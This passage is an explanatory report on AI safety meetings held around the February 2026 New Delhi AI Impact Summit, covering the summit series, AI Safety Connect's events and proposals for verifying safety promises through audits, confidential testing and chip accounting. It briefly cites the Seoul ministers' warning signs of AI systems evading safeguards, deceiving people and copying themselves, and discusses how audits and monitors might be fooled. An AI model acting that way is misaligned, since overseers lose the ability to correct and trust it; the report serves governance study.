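# Frontier AI safety talks during the February 2026 New Delhi AI summit

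## What was the New Delhi summit, and why were safety talks held on its sidelines?

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit 2026 in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025), and the first in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Heads of government, ministers and the chief executives of the largest AI companies attended, along with several hundred thousand visitors to a trade exhibition.

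The summit series began as a forum on the worst harms that advanced AI might cause. By 2026 that subject fell under one of seven official themes, and much of the detailed discussion took place at meetings that outside organisations ran the same week. One of them, AI Safety Connect, brought together around 250 people from governments, AI companies and research for a full day on 18 February, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026).

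### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse and converse, whereas older AI systems mostly did a single job, such as reading X-rays. The *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. By that definition, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026.

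Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from such models. Its two main sources are misuse, where somebody uses a model to make a weapon or mount a cyberattack, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Ministers at the Seoul summit described the warning signs in a statement included in the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A model could get around its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human permission.

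Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most cognitive tasks a person can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Neither has an agreed test, so forecasts of when they will arrive are hard to compare. The British technology trade body techUK reported in *Key Outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2026) that, in Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted AGI within five years and Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence were a couple of years away.

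### Four summits, four names

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. About 150 people attended it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants also backed a scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that several governments and companies agreed on state-led testing of new models before release, and that Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do such testing.

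Some people at Bletchley wanted to go much further. They suggested making voluntary promises legally binding, presuming a model dangerous until someone proves it safe, and letting governments test models during training. The participants left these ideas for the next two summits.

The second meeting, on 21 and 22 May 2024, was called simply the AI Seoul Summit. Ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration that named safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, and backed an international network of safety institutes. Sixteen companies made safety commitments, as the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA reports in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including India but not China, committed to identifying the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals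 ready before the Paris summit.

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India as co-chair. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement. In its one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, noted the voluntary commitments from them and promised more work on information integrity and transparency. That paragraph omits the Seoul thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign. According to MP-IDSA, Britain objected partly because the statement did not address the harder questions about national security.

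India then chose the name AI Impact Summit. By 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). AI companies had also announced voluntary pledges. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva.

*Reframing Impact*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes this history as a dilution from safety to action to impact. The focus on safety did weaken, but later than the summit names suggest. The Seoul summit dropped "safety" from its title, yet ministers there wrote about severe risk in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. The break from safety came in Paris, where India, as co-chair, helped build a broad agenda that it later broadened further for New Delhi.

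### How the week was built

"The summit" could mean either the two days for leaders and ministers or the whole programme of events. The *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Background Note*, from the government's AI programme, IndiaAI, dates the summit to 19 and 20 February, the days for leaders and ministers. By January 2026, the Press Information Bureau's explainer *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* described a five-day programme centred on Bharat Mandapam, a large convention centre. The table follows the explainer's provisional agenda and includes the day that the government added later.

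| Date (February 2026) | Main official events |
|---|---|
| 16 | Modi opens the India AI Impact Expo; panels and keynotes begin |
| 17 | Release of casebooks on AI in health, energy, education, agriculture and other fields; seminar on applied AI |
| 18 | Research Symposium; industry session; summit dinner |
| 19 | Opening ceremony, Leaders' Plenary and CEO Roundtable |
| 20 | Council of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum |
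| 21 | Extra day of the expo |

The expo was the part of the summit most visitors saw. It was due to have more than 300 exhibition pavilions and demonstrations, over 600 start-ups and 13 country pavilions, according to PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February*. Halfway through the week, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, announced that the expo would stay open until 21 February because of demand, and that only invited guests could enter on the 19th, according to News On AIR's *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21* (2026). The sixth day was therefore for the exhibition and gave diplomats no more time to negotiate.

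*Research Symposium on AI and its Impact (RSAI 2026)*, from the academic partner IIIT Hyderabad, describes the aim of the 18 February symposium as turning current AI research into real-world outcomes, with separate showcases for international work and for work from the Global South. The following day was for heads of government and chief executives. Critics cited by techUK objected that the plenary and the roundtable put multinational companies on a par with governments, while civil society, labour and human rights groups had no comparable platform.

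Three principles, which the organisers called "sutras" after the Sanskrit for guiding threads, framed all of this: People, Planet and Progress. Beneath them sat seven working groups, or "chakras", and the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) says that more than 100 countries took part in them. Their subjects were:

- human capital, meaning skills and changes in work
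- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, largely a matter of energy use
- science
- democratising AI resources, such as computing power and data
- AI for economic development and social good

Brazil and Japan co-chaired the Safe and Trusted AI Working Group. The brief that IndiaAI wrote for the group focuses on unequal access to the tools of oversight rather than on frontier risk. These tools include auditing systems, automatic bias detection, privacy technology, and "machine unlearning", which makes a trained model forget particular data. The brief also lists pre-deployment safety testing as something that poorer countries lack. It does not mention weapons or loss of control, and its examples of AI's new challenges are disrupted jobs, worsening bias and energy consumption.

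Attendance was far higher than at the earlier summits. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, counted more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and 500 AI leaders. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the exhibition drew more than 500,000 visitors (News On AIR, *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement*, 2026), while Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives an official figure of about 600,000 people in person over the whole event. Nearly all of them came for the exhibition, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people took part in policy discussions.

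### Why India chose "impact"

Indian officials started from a different concern, that poorer countries would miss the benefits of AI. IndiaAI argued in its background note that a few nations and corporations hold most AI resources, that the gap is widening, and that the resulting systems serve other people's languages and needs. In a September 2025 speech quoted by Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, Krishnan said AI was probably the last opportunity for countries of the Global South to "truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old".

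The organisers also wanted to move beyond political statements to measurable results, and they were wary of regulation that might stifle innovation. Ray calls the Indian alternative "techno-legal", meaning that engineers build the rules into a system's design so that compliance does not depend only on a regulator checking afterwards.

Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission and was one of the summit's lead organisers, discussed safety in an interview the week before for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. He said that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley Park and that over two years "the worst has not come true". He still cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence of the risks, and insisted that the safety of frontier models remained on the agenda. He also wanted data from frontier companies on how people use their models, so that governments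 could plan worker retraining.

Singh's point that the worst has not happened is the weakest part of the Indian case. People at Bletchley worried largely about models that did not exist yet, so two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that they were wrong. Transformer also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest models. The argument about access is much stronger, because it holds even if frontier risk is as grave as the pessimists think. A country with no frontier company of its own can reasonably ask what it gets from a summit about other people's models.

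Many observers outside India welcomed the change. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) praised the shift from earlier, narrower agendas to AI as a route to development, but asked what the declaration would mean for governance led by the Global South. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy organisation, told Transformer that the AI safety field had done a poor job of including the Global South in its discussions. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed, and planned to launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety at the summit with partners in several countries.

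### What safety-minded observers expected

Their expectations were low. Transformer predicted little concrete progress but said Delhi might slightly improve on Paris, since India had at least kept safety on the agenda. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, worried that seven themes would dilute what Bletchley had started. He said a good consultant would tell the hosts to push one thing, or perhaps two. One governance expert was content for the series just to survive, so that a forum would already exist if something went badly wrong later in the decade.

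Ray made a different objection. She accepted the development agenda but argued that safety had to be part of all of it instead of being a single theme. Her example is an AI adviser for small farmers. If its developers train it for good average accuracy, it may fail in extreme weather, and a confident wrong forecast can ruin a smallholder when a tentative one would not. Few people would call this a frontier risk, but it undercuts the idea that a government can pursue impact first and deal with safety later.

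The main disagreement was over whether a meeting of more than 100 countries can deal with frontier risk. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative thought it could not. She asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries far less advanced in AI, and saw no point in discussing one model's signs of rogue behaviour with every government in the world. She and her co-authors had proposed two tracks, a small one for leading countries and companies on the safety of advanced AI and a broad one on its public benefits.

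Events in Delhi only partly support her view. techUK reported that the White House official Michael Kratsios totally rejected global governance of AI, and that China was largely absent, partly because of the Chinese New Year. The wide forum did not bring the two leading powers together on safety. But a smaller one would need the same two governments, and Kratsios objected to global governance itself, not to the number of participants.

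### Official sessions, venue side events and hotel side events

People who wanted to discuss frontier risk at length therefore had to organise their own sessions, and India had made that fairly easy. In its call for proposals, IndiaAI invited organisations from anywhere in the world to host events at Bharat Mandapam between 16 and 20 February, and said it would include them in the official summit programme. It received more than 700 proposals. At the start of February, the ministry expected around 500 sessions "alongside the main programme", according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit Registers Over 35,000 Participants* (2026).

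The meetings of the week fall into three groups, according to who convened them and where:

- The official programme, in the strict sense, consists of what the Indian government and its partners convened: the opening ceremony, the Leaders' Plenary, the CEO Roundtable, the symposium and the working groups.
- Venue side events took place at Bharat Mandapam, but an outside body proposed and hosted them. The government supplied the room and the listing.
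- Hotel side events took place elsewhere in the city, where an outside body hired the room and invited its own guests.

Side events at the summit venue are hard to classify. A panel on loss of control could appear in the government's own listing even though no minister had asked for it and no negotiator had to respond to it. Counting it as official business would overstate how much attention the hosts gave to frontier risk, but omitting it would hide the fact that they allowed the subject at the venue. A hotel meeting has the opposite problem, since it might seat a minister next to a researcher from a frontier company without being reflected in anything that governments signed.

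## Which safety events took place, and who ran them?

AI Safety Connect (AISC) ran the main series of safety meetings that week: a press briefing, a full day of talks, an evening event for industry and a panel with ministers. Other organizations also held sessions on safe AI, though most meant something broader than frontier risk.

### AI Safety Connect

Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes started AISC in early 2025. They had earlier co-founded The Future Society, where Niki Iliadis works. According to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, they wanted a series of events where AI companies, academics, non-profits, governments and investors could talk to one another. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes AISC as a "Track 1.5 diplomacy organisation". Track 1 diplomacy means formal talks between governments, and Track 2 means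 talks among private experts. Track 1.5 brings officials and private experts together in talks where officials can speak without committing their governments.

AISC first met during the Paris summit in February 2025, and again during the UN General Assembly that September. S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry spoke at the second meeting, so the summit's hosts already knew the group when it came to Delhi. According to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Miailhe said in Delhi that AISC meets at every AI summit and General Assembly, about every six months, because safety discussions need "a faster tempo".

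Many groups hold events around the UN General Assembly. ITU's *Affiliate Sessions* (2026), a schedule from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists dozens for September 2026, on subjects from maternal health to space. The first UN meeting on this calendar is therefore weak evidence that AI safety was reaching the urgency of climate change and nuclear security, as the organisers' promotional copy in Electronics Media's *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks* (2025) suggested.

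The same schedule lists AISC's fourth edition, an evening event at UN headquarters on 24 September 2026 about international coordination for crisis preparedness. Its co-hosts were the UN missions of Canada, Estonia and Kenya, the United Nations Foundation, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme. The British mission, Chatham House and two other groups had scheduled an exercise for the following morning in which participants would rehearse a diplomatic response to a frontier AI incident.

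Four backers supported the main day in Delhi, according to AI Safety Connect:

- Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest
- Sympatico Ventures, which Eileen Donahoe, a former US special envoy for digital freedom, founded
- the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the most extreme risks from AI
- AISTOF, a fund that makes grants for AI safety

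Three of the four also supplied speakers. Forrest and Donahoe gave addresses on 18 February, and Donahoe moderated the ministerial panel two days later. The Future of Life Institute's policy director was at the press briefing, and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was on stage on the 18th and the 20th. This is common at conferences, but it means some of the most forceful calls for regulation came from people who were helping to pay for the event. Miailhe also has a commercial interest, because he runs PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI models and would get more business from stricter testing rules.

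The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a scientific and professional society led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-hosted the main day. Russell said it had several thousand members and nearly 200 affiliated organisations. More than 1,300 people had registered for IASEAI's conference in Paris the following week, about five times as many as AISC expected at its main day in Delhi.

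### The four events and the record of them

| Date (February 2026) | Event | Place | Partner | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (date of reports) | Press briefing | Not stated | None named | Five speakers and a moderator |
| 18 | AI Safety Connect Day | The Imperial Hotel | IASEAI | About 250 people |
| 19 | Industry evening, "Shared Responsibility" | The Imperial Hotel | DGA Group, an advisory firm | Not stated |
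| 20 | Ministerial panel, "International AI Safety Coordination" | Bharat Mandapam, Hall 6 | IASEAI and the Digital Empowerment Foundation | 200 seats |

Much of the record of these events is press-release copy carried by the Indian news agency ANI. Lokmat Times ran ANI's article on the main day with a footer stating that it came directly from an agency feed and that no editor had reviewed it. Asianet Newsable and New Kerala's *Global Leaders Unite in Delhi to Forge AI Safety Cooperation Framework* ran the same text, so the three articles are a single source. Lokmat Times' *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* (2026), an agency article on the industry evening, credits "a release". Neither article includes a question from the audience or a critic of the event. The quotations are probably accurate, since organisers have little reason to misquote their own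 guests, but the organisers chose which ones to release.

Coverage of the press briefing has a similar weakness. Two Indian technology outlets, CIOL (2026) and Voice&Data (2026), published nearly the same article, and both called the briefing "closed-door" even though it was held for journalists. The Manila Times' *"GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts* (2026), published two weeks after the summit, merges two events. It places remarks by ministers from Singapore and Malaysia on the main day, but the ministers made them at the panel on the 20th.

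That panel is the best documented because Digital Watch published a transcript, though it appears to have been produced by speech-recognition software. Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof appears as "Dick Schuh", IASEAI as "ICI", and the spear in a World Bank official's parable about a spear and a shield as a "sphere". In the transcript, Miailhe also gives the main day as Tuesday, which would be the 17th, but the registration pages and ANI both give Wednesday the 18th. The time of the ministerial panel is less certain. ANI announced it in advance for 15:30, while Digital Watch listed it afterwards at 17:00, so the later time is more likely.

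Outsiders know least about the private meetings. Miailhe told the audience on the 20th that AISC had held closed-door "scientific dialogues" with senior industry figures that day and the day before, and would publish the results soon. AISC does not appear to have published them by December 2026. The dialogues may have grown out of a New York pilot described in AI Safety Connect's *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025). Up to ten technical people from AI companies and independent safety groups were to spend two hours discussing how rival companies could coordinate on safety, and their advice would shape a series of workshops in 2026. The Chatham House Rule applied, so participants could repeat what they heard but not who had said it. Secrecy makes frank talk easier, but without a published summary, outsiders cannot tell whether the meetings achieved anything.

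### The press briefing

DQ Channels, a trade publication for Indian IT resellers, has the fullest account of the briefing. Miailhe and Hodes appeared with Renata Dwan of the Simon Institute for Long-term Governance, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, and Stephen Clare. Clare is lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

Miailhe wanted the journalists to drop the idea that safety and innovation compete. He said that the leading AI companies were now "industrialists", not start-ups, and that strict safety standards would create jobs in India and skills it could export. DQ Channels picked up this argument and told its readers that they could soon charge for testing models, assessing risks and advising on compliance. Miailhe also said that India must not ignore the race to superintelligence, though he spent much of his time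 on more immediate concerns such as work, children and synthetic media.

Dwan talked about global inequality in AI. By her figures, 87% of notable AI models come from the United States and China, 91% of venture capital goes to high-income countries, and only 7% of data centres are in the Global South. She also said that 40% of ChatGPT's users live in middle-income countries and that 40% use it for health advice. She asked whether its training covers the diseases common in India, Nigeria or Indonesia. DQ Channels gives no source for these numbers, and it is unclear whether the second 40% refers to all users or only those in middle-income countries. Her question is a good one either way, because a model can pass all its developer's tests and still give poor advice about dengue fever.

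Brakel argued that open-source models, which anyone can download, might not free countries from dependence on foreign companies. He said China and the United States hold 90% of the world's computing power, so even open systems may run on infrastructure that a few actors control. He added that giving up control over a model could make misuse more likely.

Clare came closest to discussing frontier risk. He said that some companies had added safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out people using new models to develop very serious weapons, including biological ones. He described an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes faster than public evidence about it accumulates, so governments must either act on incomplete information or wait and risk the harm. For some of these risks, there would be no conclusive evidence until a disaster happened.

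Hodes closed by calling AISC's work "infrastructure for advanced coordination". He wanted channels between companies, governments and civil society, including between the United States and China, to be in place before AI systems become dangerous enough to make them necessary.

### The day at The Imperial Hotel

AISC warned in its invitation to the main day that competition between countries was splitting safety rules along geopolitical lines, and that safety could become "a privilege of advanced economies". Panels began at 9:30 a.m. The programme split into technical and policy tracks after lunch, and the day ended with a dinner. ANI counted nine panels across five themes, including India's approach to safety, the role of middle powers and mechanisms for international coordination. Schoof gave a special address on what middle powers can do.

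Miailhe opened by saying that developers were racing to build more capable systems and that "safety is clearly not the priority". Forrest, in his opening address, called it "absolutely irresponsible on a historical scale" to release AI without regulating its dangers. He proposed measuring the harms first and then regulating whatever people can measure. ANI's article mentions no specific law, limit or regulator he had in mind, so the speech is better evidence of how strongly one large donor feels than of what he wants governments to do.

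Donahoe argued that safety supports innovation, because governments, companies and citizens will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it to be reliable and safe. She was addressing people in Washington and Silicon Valley who see safety as an obstacle to innovation. Her argument works well for failures that customers notice, but much less well for frontier risk. A bank that keeps getting wrong answers from a model will stop paying for it. If the model instead has a small chance of helping a stranger build a weapon, the bank loses nothing by using it, and the developer has little commercial reason to fix the problem. Donahoe also said that the most urgent risks cross borders and need cross-border solutions, which is a case for agreements between governments and does not depend on customers.

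Amitabh Kant, who led India's G20 negotiations and once ran the government think tank NITI Aayog, gave a speech that would have suited the official stage. He said that AI is "not fit for purpose" if women, farmers and students do not use it. His model was India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and other functions that public services and businesses build on. He also argued that the first mover never wins with a new technology, so India's size and many languages put it in a strong position. "Never" is too strong, and the argument assumes that the first mover does no lasting damage to everyone else, which people who worry about losing control of AI doubt. ANI's account of the speech includes no remarks from Kant on severe risks.

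Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, discussed the direction of frontier AI with Tallinn. He said that AI systems would be capable of most cognitive tasks that humans can perform "in a matter of years, not decades". That amounts to AGI, though his timetable is less specific than Demis Hassabis's five years. Their agreement still carries some weight because Hassabis runs a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near, whereas Bengio has no frontier model to sell and concludes instead that the world is unprepared.

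Lucilla Sioli, director of the European AI Office, said the EU uses voluntary codes of practice to help companies comply with its rules, and that 27 companies had signed up. She hoped the summit would look at how different countries' experience could later contribute to a common framework.

Four smaller sessions ran alongside the main stage:

- SaferAI, a French non-profit, presented its work on quantitative risk modelling, which tries to put numbers on how likely and how damaging a given misuse of AI would be. It also made the case for research into AI that is safe by design. AI Safety Connect (2026) lists 67 attendees.
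- The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, launched a brief to help governments decide whether to buy a large language model or build their own. This session drew the largest listed attendance of the day's smaller sessions, 95 according to AI Safety Connect.
- A demonstration fair showed tools for evaluating generative AI, resisting manipulation by AI, checking the safety of AI toys and teaching AI ethics. AI Safety Connect lists 39 attendees for it.
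- A workshop on red lines brought together officials from Denmark, Brazil, Japan and Singapore, a member of the European Parliament and an AI adviser to the Vatican, according to the programme from AI Safety Connect.

These attendance figures come from an online registration system and may include people who signed up but never came. If they are roughly right, the most popular of the three sessions with a count was the one furthest from frontier risk, about whether to buy or build a model. Officials in many countries face that question this year, and it fits the Indian government's agenda better than AISC's.

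### The industry evening and the ministerial panel

AI Safety Connect (AISC) returned to the hotel on 19 February to hold an evening event with DGA Group on how companies make safety decisions. AISC's *Shared Responsibility* explains that the event focused on industry because frontier developers and large cloud companies hold most of the resources, so their evaluation and risk management methods increasingly determine what "trusted AI" means for its users.

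Guests at the panel on the 20th had to register for the summit itself, and seats were first come, first served, according to AI Safety Connect's *International AI Safety Coordination*, which lists 128 attendees for a hall with 200 seats. The panel was meant to turn the findings of the 18th into action points for governments, with the head of the OECD and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia on stage. It was AISC's best chance to reach people from the official summit, but it took place on the second of the two days for leaders and ministers, which was late to change a negotiated text.

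### Safety events by other organisers

The largest of the other safety programmes took place on 17 February at the Le Méridien hotel. Its hosts were the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. According to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review*, the two had set up a joint programme in 2025 to give academics and civil society more influence at the summit. The government recognised the day as an "Official Satellite Event", although no ministry had convened it.

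Three of its workshops dealt directly with safety, according to the agenda in Global Network Initiative's *Reinforcements & Learning* (2026). The organisers last updated the agenda on 12 February, so it shows the planned sessions and speakers.

The workshop most closely related to frontier risk was about international leadership on safety and security. Its premise was that many countries must manage risks from frontier models but lack the testing capacity and evaluation methods to do so, and it aimed to find shared approaches and tools they could adopt. Hodes was due to speak alongside people from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase, a UN crime research institute and the AI Now Institute. The planned panel had a wider range of opinion than most of AISC's events, since AI Now is a persistent critic of the companies on it.

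Another workshop discussed what "AI safety" means. The organisers complained that people use the term for existential risk, national security, discrimination and harm to individual users without a common understanding of how these relate. They wanted to replace abstract talk of risk with clear categories of harm to individuals, communities and societies. Such categories would help with deepfakes or biased data, where the victims are easy to identify, but they are harder to apply to loss of control, which has no victims yet and could affect everyone at once. The third workshop covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and techniques for keeping them safe and protecting people's rights.

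The whole day was on the record, so anyone present could quote a speaker by name. In its *Reflections and Recommendations*, the Global Network Initiative later called for regular, open consultations with a published timetable, so that outside groups could help shape the agenda of AI governance meetings.

This day's programme overlapped a good deal with AISC's. Iliadis, the Danish tech ambassador Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, and the Brazilian foreign ministry's AI adviser were on both. A count of safety events would therefore overstate how many people in Delhi were working on safety.

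At Bharat Mandapam itself, sessions on safe AI were mostly short and wide-ranging. On 16 February, Globethics, an ethics organisation, held a 55-minute roundtable on turning safety principles into enforceable policy. Its speakers came from ethics, international policy and peace research, and the topics included threats to social stability and to the reliability of information. Globethics' *Trust as a Global Imperative* (2026) also lists a panel the next morning on how AI in public services could exclude large numbers of people. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian non-profit, organised the panel. AISC was one of the partners, although the panel had little to do with frontier risk.

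Two sessions in Digital Watch's collection discussed methods in more detail. In Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers*, Bengio and another speaker, Nelson, said there is a gap between scientific evidence and legislation. They wanted scientists to give governments policy options without recommending one. A panel on 20 February discussed benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. According to Digital Watch's *Building the Next Wave of AI* (2026), the panel opened with the argument that safety benchmarks should be based on real use and keep changing with the technology. The moderator promoted the RAISE Index, which scores how safe and responsible an AI system is.

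Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, released *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* during the week. Work on it began after the Paris summit and took a year. Assurance means the audits, tests and certificates that give outsiders a reason to trust an AI system.

Globethics hoped its roundtable would inform the summit's outcomes, but it met only three days before the leaders did. An earlier closed-door dialogue in New Delhi had a better chance of doing so. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported in October 2025 that it had organised the dialogue with two Indian think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, and that the IT ministry had designated it an official pre-summit event. The Indian government's principal scientific adviser attended, as did Russell, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, staff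 from Britain's AI safety institute, and people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of the three panels was on international governance and safety, and the organisers said the findings would feed into deliberations on the summit's outputs.

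## How could promises about AI safety be verified?

AI Safety Connect's speakers wanted more than statements of principle. At the press briefing they asked for testing standards, certification, verification technology and cross-border governance mechanisms, CIOL reported. According to Voice&Data, they argued that advanced AI would need standards, inspections and compliance systems, as earlier industrial revolutions had.

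The journalist Punam Singh (2026) presents the fullest case for certification in *India can export AI trust as a service*. Nicolas Miailhe called AI systems "big black boxes that need to be better understood" and expected every country to have the same problems with them. The panel suggested reliability certificates for AI health tools, modelled on medical qualifications, and Indian laboratories to check foreign models for hidden biases and security backdoors.

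The medical comparison is only partly apt. Patients rely on a doctor's licence because they cannot examine the doctor's knowledge. But a developer can change a model overnight, and a certificate for a health tool would not cover the more powerful models a company keeps for its own use. An Indian laboratory would also depend on the access foreign developers chose to give it.

None of the press reports explains how verification would work. They name no measuring device, inspection procedure or certification body. *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* (Sharma, 2026) lists verification as a recurring theme but gives no method.

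At the ministerial panel on 20 February, Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, wanted a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which could grow into an international response centre, according to Digital Watch. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Cormann's framework would help governments learn from failures only if companies reported their own failures honestly, and somebody would still have to check that they did.

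### What a verifier has to check

Researchers have worked out possible methods in much more detail. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, start with a developer or government declaring its AI chips and what it uses them for. A verifier then has to confirm four things:

- The chips really did the declared work.
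- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- There are no large data centres missing from the declaration.

The verifier could be an international body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with arms treaties. A cheater has to defeat only one of the four checks. For example, a company could pass every test on a declared model while training a more dangerous one elsewhere.

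### Audits, interviews and whistleblowing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent private auditors to check developers' safety and security claims against non-public evidence. Auditors would examine the company as well as its models, reviewing training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power and minutes of safety decisions, and interviewing staff. They could find out, for example, that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run, or was using a risky model internally without safeguards.

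Audits can detect more when auditors rely less on the company's word. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a single system. At level 2, they get deeper access and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level soon for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception, so today's audits are better at detecting mistakes than deliberate lies.

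Audits catch some mistakes. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then fixed them. But a company's systems change so often that an audit can be out of date within weeks, so the researchers propose that findings lapse automatically when the conditions they were based on change.

Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. The paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. Several of its authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from a larger audit market. This is a reason to take the independence rules seriously, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

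Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what a company or government leaves out of its records. Inspectors would interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies, and a protected channel would let employees report a violation without going public. As Baker and colleagues note, both methods have precedents and need no new technology, so governments could start now.

Whether whistleblowers would expose a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal those people are. A months-long training run on thousands of chips involves a large staff, any of whom might talk. A handful of people running a copied model would be much harder to catch this way. Whistleblowers also need protection from their own governments, which an international body would struggle to provide inside an uncooperative state.

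### Confidential outside access to models

When a tester examines a model directly, the developer worries that the tester will steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The tester worries that the developer will see the questions in advance and prepare the model for them, or submit a safer model than the one it uses. Testing the public product avoids the risk of theft but covers only what the company has released.

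Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips, is meant to solve this. The developer and the tester agree on a program and inspect its code. The developer then supplies the model and the tester supplies the test questions, both encrypted so that only that program can unlock them. The chip runs the program without showing either party the other's secrets, and attaches a digital signature to the result to prove which program produced it. The two sides can limit the result to "pass" or "fail", so that it reveals almost nothing about the model.

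A government institute or treaty body could use this method to learn whether a model fails an agreed test. It could also check whether the tested model is the deployed one by confirming that both use the same code and weights. It would learn nothing about models the developer never submitted, and the method would not make up for a weak test.

Baker and colleagues describe a small pilot of the method, in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. But they expect attackers could break current versions of the technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. The pilot is good evidence that the method can work with a willing company, but not that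 it would work between hostile states.

### Accounting for chips and computation

Large AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than algorithms or data. Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version could begin immediately if governments gave inspectors access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

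As well as counting chips, a verifier would need to check what they are used for. Each data centre would log its work, and the verifier would re-run a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. If the results matched, the verifier would add up the chip-hours in the log and check whether the chips had enough unlogged time for a secret training run.

Small rounding differences complicate the comparison, because a cheat can blame any mismatch on them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if it knows the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. This removes the excuse when people are using a finished model, but leaves the question open for training.

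Other researchers want to check the log against physical measurements:

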